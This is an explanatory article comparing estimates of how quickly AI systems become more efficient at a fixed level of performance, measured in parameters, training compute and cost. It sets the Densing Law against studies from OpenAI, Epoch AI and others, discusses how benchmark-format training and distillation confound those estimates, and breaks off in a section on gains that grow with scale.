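# The Densing Law compared with other estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency progress

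## Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer resources. In December 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest proposed the Densing Law, an estimate of how fast this happens for language models. They estimated that the number of parameters a model needs for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.3 months. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Researchers who studied other resources, or other kinds of AI, have estimated halving times from about a month to well over a year.

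AI improves partly because developers use more resources and partly because they use them more efficiently. A rising benchmark score reflects both, so all these estimates measure efficiency at a fixed level of performance. Researchers choose a level, find the system that reaches it with the fewest resources at each date, and track how that amount falls over time.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an ongoing contest, is a nearly pure example of measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance. Entrants train a small language model to a set level of predictive accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training took 45 minutes in early 2024, about 3 minutes by January 2025, and later 2 minutes 20 seconds. The contest covers only one small model size, so, as Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark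 Energy of AI Progress*, it misses any improvement whose benefit depends on scale.

### Parameters, training compute and money

The main estimates measure efficiency in parameters, training compute or money. The number of parameters matters to anyone who has to fit a model into a phone's memory. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Money can mean the cost of training a model or the price of running it.

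For language models, a simple approximation ties parameters to training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To process one token, the network does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six per parameter for each token.

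Performance can mean a benchmark score, but it can also mean loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and compute grow. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by about 0.95 so long as data is plentiful. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted another version to more than 400 training runs:

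L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite network, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Because the two penalties add up, a small model trained on more text can match a larger model trained on less.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more data than the language model Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the formula took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Measured by parameter count, efficiency at least quadrupled. But the two models used roughly the same training compute, so a measure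 based on compute would need a separate estimate of how much the improvement was worth.

### From halving times to yearly rates

Most studies report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the resource needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half. If the halving time is T months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. Conversely, if the resource needed falls F-fold over M months, the halving time is M / log₂F months.

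Moore's law, the best-known yardstick, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI researchers often use the name for the corresponding trend in computing power per dollar, as OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* does.

| Halving time | Yearly gain | Resource still needed after one year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 12× | 8% | Parameters, under the Densing Law |
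| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% | Training compute for language models |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 59% | Training compute for image classifiers |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 71% | Moore's law |

The conversion puts the rates on the same time scale, but they still measure different quantities. For the same set of models, the number of parameters needed could fall 12× per year while the training compute needed falls 2.8× per year, as the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla suggests.

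### Retraining image classifiers to match AlexNet

The 16-month figure comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which is the simplest of these studies and now mostly of historical interest. The two OpenAI researchers asked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers fixed the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label is among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

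Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks from scratch, mostly using open-source code, and noted when each one matched AlexNet's performance. They calculated the compute by multiplying the number of epochs (full passes through the training images) by the number of images and the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 epochs over 1.28 million images at 0.77 billion operations each, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁶ operations on this count. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image, or about 2.0 × 10¹⁵.

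That is 44 times less, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years. This works out to one doubling every 15 months or so, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. Moore's law would have given an 11× improvement over the same period.

EfficientNet's 44× gain came from 22× fewer epochs and 2× less compute per epoch, so most of its advantage was that it needed far fewer passes over the training data. GoogLeNet needed 11× fewer epochs than AlexNet but used 2.6× as much compute on each, for a net gain of 4.3×. Some of the improvement came simply from using smaller networks. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a 2015 network that was larger than this modest target required, they reduced compute by a factor of 2.1 without any new idea about how to build networks.

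The 44× gain depends partly on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30× if training had ended at epoch 62. That would lengthen the halving time by less than two months.

More worryingly, the measured efficiency depended on the schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that the training algorithm makes at each step. The standard settings cut the rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks passed AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, right after the cut. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose by 2 to 4×, with no meaningful difference in the networks' final accuracy. A fourfold error in the total would turn 44× into 11×, the same gain as Moore's law. EfficientNet's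 number did not depend on this change, because it came from the network's own developers, but they too had altered the early part of training, shortening the warm-up from five epochs to one.

The method also probably underestimates progress, because it measures only the improvements made after a system first reaches the target performance. It therefore excludes whatever AlexNet itself contributed in 2012. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time breakthroughs make up most of algorithmic progress. However, the method also counts only the final training run, which makes progress look faster. An automated search over many possible designs produced EfficientNet, and the 44× figure excludes the compute used for that search.

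### Why they counted operations

Hernandez and Brown considered counting parameters but decided against it. In their experience, the number of operations limited research more than memory or communication between chips did. They also cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems would cost to run.

The choice between counting parameters and counting training compute matters a lot. SqueezeNet's designers reported in 2016 that the network matched AlexNet's accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters. When Hernandez and Brown retrained it, it needed about 3.6 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Over the roughly four years between the two networks, that is a halving time of 8 or 9 months for parameters and about 26 months for compute.

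### Faster rates in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress outside image classification. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched an earlier translation system called Seq2Seq with 61× less compute three years later, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with 8× less compute after about a year, a halving every four months. Progress was fastest in the video game Dota 2, where OpenAI retrained its system with 5× less compute two months later. That would be a halving every 25 days, but OpenAI's summary of the study gives the interval as three months, which would mean a halving about every 39 days.

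The game figures are weak evidence of long-run rates. Each largely reflects one group improving on its own recent system, and Hernandez and Brown say that they belong to a different regime from the image results. The original Dota system also trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, so some of its compute went into adapting to those changes and doesn't reflect inefficiency. Still, the fast rates are plausible. OpenAI suggests that a new capability often takes a great deal of compute at first and then much less as developers refine it. If so, a measurement that starts just after a breakthrough will tend to find a fast rate.

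### The same accuracy in dollars

Hernandez and Brown also found that the training compute needed to reach a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, fell 10× in four years, a halving time of 17 months. The cost in dollars fell much further. In Stanford's DAWNBench competition, the cost of training a network to about this accuracy fell 184× within a year, from an initial benchmark of $2,323 to $12.60 for the best entry.

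Training cost in dollars also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing, and software that keeps the chips busy, which a count of operations leaves out. The two figures also reflect different improvements, since the 10× came from replacing ResNet-50 with a newer EfficientNet, while the $12.60 entry still trained a ResNet-50.

A 184× drop in cost in under a year is a halving every month and a half, but the decline then slowed. The leaderboard of Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* dates the $12.60 run to September 2018 (Hernandez and Brown's paper gives 2017) and lists a record of $7.43 in March 2020, which implies a halving time of about two years.

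An estimate covering a longer period falls between those above. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training a language model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in early 2026. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, halving about every nine months.

### A statistical estimate for the same task

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also studied ImageNet, but used published results instead of retraining models. They collected the accuracy, training compute and dataset size of about a hundred classifiers and fitted a formula resembling a scaling law, with publication year as an additional variable. If a 2018 network does better than a 2014 network with the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

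In Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, each later year adds 0.159 to a quantity they call effective compute, and each unit of the natural logarithm of actual compute adds 0.154. A year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8, and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 years, or about eight months. When they refitted the formula to many resampled versions of their data, the halving time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

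They found progress nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown did, but their interval is wide enough to include Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. They offer two reasons for the difference, and neither is fully convincing.

One explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their own table doesn't support this at AlexNet's level. Old designs can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes new designs look less impressive, whereas a hard target may be out of reach for old designs at any realistic budget. In the table, the halving time does drop at high accuracy, from 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy (only the single best guess counts) to 0.67 months for 88%. But AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, where the table gives between seven and eight months, not 16. Hernandez and Brown also got almost the same rate at ResNet-50's level as at AlexNet's.

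The other reason is that retrained copies of old networks benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some progress. This seems odd for a study that counts operations, since a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Faster software could well affect Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures, though. When they could not count operations directly from a paper, they inferred compute from training time, often assuming that chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Under that assumption, software that shortened training would be counted as algorithmic progress.

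Their data were also too sparse to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down, so the nine-month figure is an average over roughly a decade of image classifiers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still gives it a one-sixth weight in an estimate of how fast AI efficiency is improving, alongside a similar figure of 8.4 months for training language models.

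## How the Densing Law counts progress in parameters

Gopher and Chinchilla make an easy comparison, because the smaller model was also the better one. Most models differ in both size and score, so Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure each one against a common yardstick: a family of reference models that they trained themselves. A model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark score. Dividing this by the model's real size gives its capability density:

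density = effective parameter size / actual parameter size

An 8-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

If the highest density doubles, a model should need half as many parameters to reach a given score. This assumes that density doesn't depend much on size. According to Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the team's core hypothesis is that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density, regardless of size.

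### From a benchmark score to an effective size

Training reference models at every size would cost far too much, so Xiao and colleagues trained small ones and extrapolated. They used six sizes, from about 5 million to 828 million parameters, and trained each on between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter. The text came from the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, a small model from the same research group. They then fitted a scaling law:

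L = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues without the constant E and with a different loss. The loss here measures how badly a model predicts the answers to benchmark questions, given the questions, not how badly it predicts ordinary text. Since most benchmarks supply only a final answer, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write out the reasoning for every question and included those steps in the loss.

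A second formula converts loss into a benchmark score. The reference models were no use here, because models that small mostly guess at random. Xiao and colleagues instead used finished MiniCPM-3 models and their intermediate checkpoints, ranging from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve):

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here c, γ, l and d are fitted constants. The curve is flat at high loss, where models guess, and at low loss, where they approach the maximum score. When the researchers fitted the curve to models below 4 billion parameters, it predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

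To get a model's effective size, they run both formulas backwards. The sigmoid converts the model's score into a loss, L̂. The scaling law then gives the number of parameters that would produce that loss, but only once they choose a number of training tokens. They set this number, D0, at 1 trillion:

N̂ = (a / (L̂ − b/D0^β))^(1/α)

This is a long extrapolation. The largest reference model was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the formula assumes. Google's Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, so its effective size is roughly 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model.

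### A doubling every three months or so

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models, starting with Meta's Llama-1 from February 2023. They used five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), BBH (logical reasoning), MATH (competition-style mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Where possible, they took the scores from the developers' reports.

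Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. That is at least a thirtyfold rise, or about five doublings, in under two years. The Densing Law is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the record density:

ln(ρmax) = At + B

Here ρmax is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since Llama-1's release. The preprint's summary gives A ≈ 0.007 and a doubling time of 3.3 months, while its main text gives A ≈ 0.0073 and 95 days, or about 3.1 months. The later analysis in Tsinghua University's announcement covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months. All three doubling times correspond to similar yearly gains, between 11× and 14×.

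The line fits with an R² of 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the version. This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because a record can only rise and only a few models set one. But individual pairs of models show a similar pace. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B from the previous September with about 35% of the parameters, which implies that the number of parameters needed halved in a little under three months.

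Progress seems to have been slower before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Xiao and colleagues found A ≈ 0.0048 before the release, which means density doubled about every 4.7 months. This estimate uses MMLU alone, which allowed them to include models back to GPT-3. They attribute the later acceleration to more investment and to good small open models, which let more researchers take part.

A high score doesn't imply a high density. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of its time but far from the densest. Compressing a large model doesn't usually raise its density either. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their larger originals. The smaller models had been made by pruning (removing parts of the network) or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that the others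 had too little training after compression.

### Extra training tokens count as progress

The choice of 1 trillion tokens has an odd consequence. Suppose a developer copies the reference recipe exactly but trains a model of N parameters on D tokens instead of D0. Its effective size N' is the size at which a reference model trained on D0 tokens would have the same loss:

a/N'^α + b/D0^β = a/N^α + b/D^β

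Rearranging gives:

a/N'^α = a/N^α + b/D^β − b/D0^β

If D is larger than D0, the last two terms add up to a negative number, so N' must be larger than N. The density is then above 1, even if the developer used no new methods and only trained the model for longer.

The effect can be large. This example uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own models, not those in the Densing Law: a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a penalty of 0.1745 for finite size and 0.0840 for finite data. A reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a data penalty of 0.1793, so to match the first model, its size penalty must be 0.1745 + 0.0840 − 0.1793 = 0.0792. That takes about 82 billion parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model has a density of about 10.

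Because it trains on more data, the small model uses about 1.5 times as much training compute as the 82-billion-parameter reference model, even though its density is ten times as high. By the usual approximation of 6 × N × D, the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations and the reference model takes 4.9 × 10²³.

The figure of 10 is very sensitive to the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula in 2024, and their constants lower the figure to about 3. The original constants also give absurd results for larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has total penalties of 0.167, which is less than the data penalty alone of any reference model. No reference model could match it, however large, so its effective size would be infinite. Longer training can therefore raise density by very different amounts at different sizes, which is hard to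 reconcile with the hypothesis that models made in the same way share one density.

### Llama-1 65B and Llama-3 8B

Two of Meta's models show the same trade-off in practice. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for the older model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives those for the newer one.

| | Llama-1 65B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65.2 billion | 8 billion |
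| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| MMLU score, base model | 63.4 | 66.7 |

The newer model scores slightly higher on MMLU with one-eighth as many parameters, but it took about 1.3 times as much training compute. By this measure, Meta's parameter efficiency improved greatly in little more than a year, while its training-compute efficiency barely changed.

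The newer model compares better on some other benchmarks. It scores 20.3 on MATH against the older model's 10.6, and 37.2 on HumanEval against 23.7, so Meta did get better results in mathematics and programming from roughly the same compute. On some common-sense tests, such as PIQA and WinoGrande, the older model's reported scores are slightly higher.

Meta made this trade on purpose. Touvron and colleagues argue that a developer who expects heavy use should prefer the model that is cheapest to run, even if a larger one would reach the same performance with less training. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on only about 200 billion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the later gains mainly to better and more varied data and to more training, since the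 architecture had hardly changed.

Extra tokens can't explain the whole rise in density, though. Meta trained the Llama-1 models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, about what the formula assumes for the reference models, and their density was still below 0.1. By the Densing Law's measure, a reference model could therefore match a Llama-1 model with less than a tenth of the parameters and a similar amount of data. Xiao and colleagues credit the growth in density largely to more and better training data. But "better" could mean data that a model learns more from, or data that looks more like the benchmarks.

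### Practising for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the second possibility in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from cheating, where a benchmark's own questions end up in the training data. A developer can legitimately include similar questions or choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark results. Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023.

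The researchers compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, according to whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each benchmark, the researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

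After this practice, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, with some going from random guessing to respectable scores. When the researchers gave the practice only to a copy of each older model, the copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' initial lead.

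Changing the test format had a similar effect. MMLU normally lists four options and has the model pick a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1. Much of the improvement was therefore in handling the multiple-choice format. The drop also suggests that the gains didn't come from memorising leaked questions, since a model that had memorised the answers should have kept some of its lead.

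Meta's own numbers fit this pattern. Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-1 65B to follow instructions, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4 to 68.9. That is higher than the Llama-3 8B base model's score of 66.7 and close to its fine-tuned version's 69.4.

How much this weakens the Densing Law depends on what the law is used for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues held training compute fixed, not parameters, so their results don't rule out real savings in parameters. They note that Llama-3 8B closely matches Llama-2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and used similar training compute. That saving is real for someone who needs a model that fits on a phone, but it looks much more like the result of longer training than of better algorithms. After the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of training compute shrank about sixfold.

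Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models because the tuning data might resemble the benchmarks, but they concede that many developers now train base models on such data too, which makes the density estimates inaccurate. They also acknowledge that some developers optimise too heavily for benchmarks, and that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They suggest testing models on newly written questions. This would expose models that had memorised leaked answers, but models trained on the benchmark's format would still have an advantage if the new questions used a similar one.

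### Rare facts show almost no gain

Practice should help much less with obscure facts. A model can learn one method for solving equations and use it many times, but it has to store each obscure fact, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, separately. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If so, smaller models can't keep matching larger ones forever on questions about such facts.

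Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest ask about such things as the research field of a computer scientist whom few people cite. Li fitted a formula to the results of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β0 + β1 × log₁₀(N) + β2 × months

The coefficient β2 is the monthly improvement among models of the same size. Without the time term, β1 is 0.149, so ten times as many parameters adds about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, waiting that long would add as much as doubling the parameters, which is 0.149 × log₁₀(2), or about 4.5 points. Li gives this as +0.0129 a month. The measured β2 was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so open models of a given size got little or no better at recalling rare facts in almost three years.

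By contrast, Li found that benchmark scores at a fixed model size rose by about 0.6 points a month on MMLU and 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, they rose by only 0.03 points a month. These comparisons are rougher than Li's main result because they use scores published by developers, for 30 models on each of the first two benchmarks and only 10 on SimpleQA. They are consistent with the finding that newer models' lead on MMLU has little to do with greater factual knowledge.

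Some newer models more often decline to answer when they are unsure. Li's scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer, so more frequent refusals could hide some gains in knowledge. The clearest examples are closed models from Anthropic, which are not among the 100 in this test, but the same may be true of some open models.

An independent check of an earlier version of Li's paper found serious problems, including ambiguous questions and code that didn't score answers as the paper described. Fixing them changed Li's estimates of the sizes of closed models severalfold. But the checkers still found a lack of progress on rare facts, even when they controlled for each model's developer and family. Li has since revised the scoring and removed many of the ambiguous questions, and the result on rare facts stayed nearly the same.

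The checkers conclude that this result holds for rare facts but doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, since Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover pure factual recall. Their reading is more convincing than Li's claim that the result falsifies the law. The checkers still distrust the law because it relies on tiny in-house reference models and doesn't control for obvious confounders. In particular, they ask whether density has risen simply because developers use more and more compute to train small models.

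## How fast the training compute for a given performance falls

Counting training compute removes this confounder because every extra training token adds to the total. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute a language model needs for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7× a year. Later estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

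### A scaling law with progress built in

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, 231 of which had enough published information to use. They judged each model by its loss on text from Wikipedia (WikiText) and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. Training on exam-style questions should affect these losses much less than it affects scores on a benchmark like MMLU.

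They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but replaced the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" ones:

L = E + A/Neff^α + B/Deff^β

Neff = N × e^(gN × t)

Deff = D × e^(gD × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and gN and gD are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token go further. Effective parameters double every TN = ln 2 / gN years, and effective data every TD = ln 2 / gD. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up:

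1/TC = 1/TN + 1/TD

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Effective parameters differ from the Densing Law's effective parameter size, which includes gains from extra training text. Here the extra tokens are counted in D, an input, and only the improvement that N and D can't explain counts as progress.

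In the fit, far more of the progress comes from data efficiency than from parameter efficiency. If this split is right, the number of parameters needed fell slowly when the amount of training text stayed the same. But Anson Ho, one of the paper's first authors, says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, while the total for compute was much more stable. Ho reports this in *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, a 2026 review of the field for the research group Epoch AI.

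Even the total is uncertain. The original 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and Ho's review gives a wider one, based on updated data, of 1.5× to 64× a year. One problem is that compute rose over time and later models were usually larger, so the fit has to divide the improvement between two similar trends. The method also can't separate better data from better algorithms, because cleaner text and a network that learns more from the same text both show up as growth in effective data.

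The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time. Ho calls MIT researcher Parker Whitfill's objection to this assumption "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", since correcting for it could make progress look much slower. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption. They related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across developers between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025) was equivalent to using 7.5× as much compute, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

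The differences between models were much larger. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A trend through a few record-setting models could therefore reflect who happened to release a model, and when, more than the field's progress.

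### Newer estimates, from 3.5× to 60× a year

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. They first estimated how much extra compute lengthens the horizon, using two model families (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. They then calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the actual rise in horizons, and subtracted the growth in physical compute. The remainder is about 3.5× a year (95% interval about 2× to 37×), which means the compute needed for a given horizon halves every 6.6 months. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one includes some gains from post-training, the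 tuning that follows the main training on text, but a crucial step, estimating the effect of compute on the horizon, relies on only two model families.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale. They assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year, which is a halving time of about 4.6 months.

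The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20× a year, while the two older families give 4× and 5×. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives the fastest estimate, using a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. For models from 2023 to 2025, the required compute falls 16× a year on the median line, halving about every three months. A weighted average across levels gives a fall of about 60× a year, halving every two months. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

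Lines like these are fitted to few points, so their slopes can be far off. Ho notes that one capability level gives a rate of 30,000× a year. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. That is implausibly fast for algorithmic progress, and it is more likely that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of performance.

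Ho's best guess from these studies is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho describes this as a judgment rather than a calculation and admits it might change from day to day. Ho also derives a slower rate, 2× to 5× a year, by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute but scores far lower on MMLU. Even that rate may be too high, because practice on the test format raises MMLU scores considerably.

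| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Capability in general | 10× | 3.6 months |
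| Scher, median | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Average of ten benchmarks | 60× | 2 months |

The disagreement matters for forecasts. Tadepalli modelled whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power, and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all other inputs combined.

### Why 10× a year doesn't confirm the Densing Law

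The 3.6-month halving time is for training compute, while the Densing Law's similar figure of 3.3 months is for parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the parameters needed fell 12× a year while compute fell 10×, the number of training tokens could have grown only about 1.2× a year. But Meta increased training tokens more than tenfold between Llama-1 65B and Llama-3 8B, in little more than a year.

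The two figures also differ in scope, since the Densing Law covers base models before any tuning, while Ho's guess includes post-training. Ho's review cites an earlier estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks as much as using about 10× the training compute would. These models also cost much more to run, and training compute figures don't include that cost.

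### Compute hidden in the training data

Distillation can make a model look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Counting only that 3%, the efficiency gain is more than thirtyfold. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took about 103% of BERT's compute. Compute can go uncounted in the same way when a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model.

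Whether to count the larger model's training compute depends on the question. A company that wants to match an existing system may be able to train on that system's outputs, so only the smaller model's compute is relevant. Scher calls this "catch-up" progress and includes distilled models in the estimate. An estimate of how far better methods could improve the best models with a fixed amount of compute should exclude distilled models, because distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't by itself create better ones. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded them for roughly this reason and still found that the compute needed fell 6× a year, so distillation probably doesn't explain the whole decline, although developers don't always disclose it.

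Other improvements in data may matter just as much. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge writes that progress from 2022 to 2024 came largely from scaling up models and data, and that new architectures and training algorithms have only recently started to contribute more. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, targeted at the tasks they want a model to do well.

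In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a typical public training recipe and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

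Together, the newest recipe and the newest data improved compute efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44×, so the gains overlap considerably. At the combined rate, the compute needed halves about every 18 months, far slower than any estimate in the table. Patel and Han suggest that their experiments, which used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, were too small to show many of the gains.

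### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present the strongest evidence that scale matters. They set out to explain the 2024 study's estimate of a 22,000× gain between 2014 and 2023, which that study had extrapolated from its trend. No comparison in the 2024 data showed a gain of even 10,000×.

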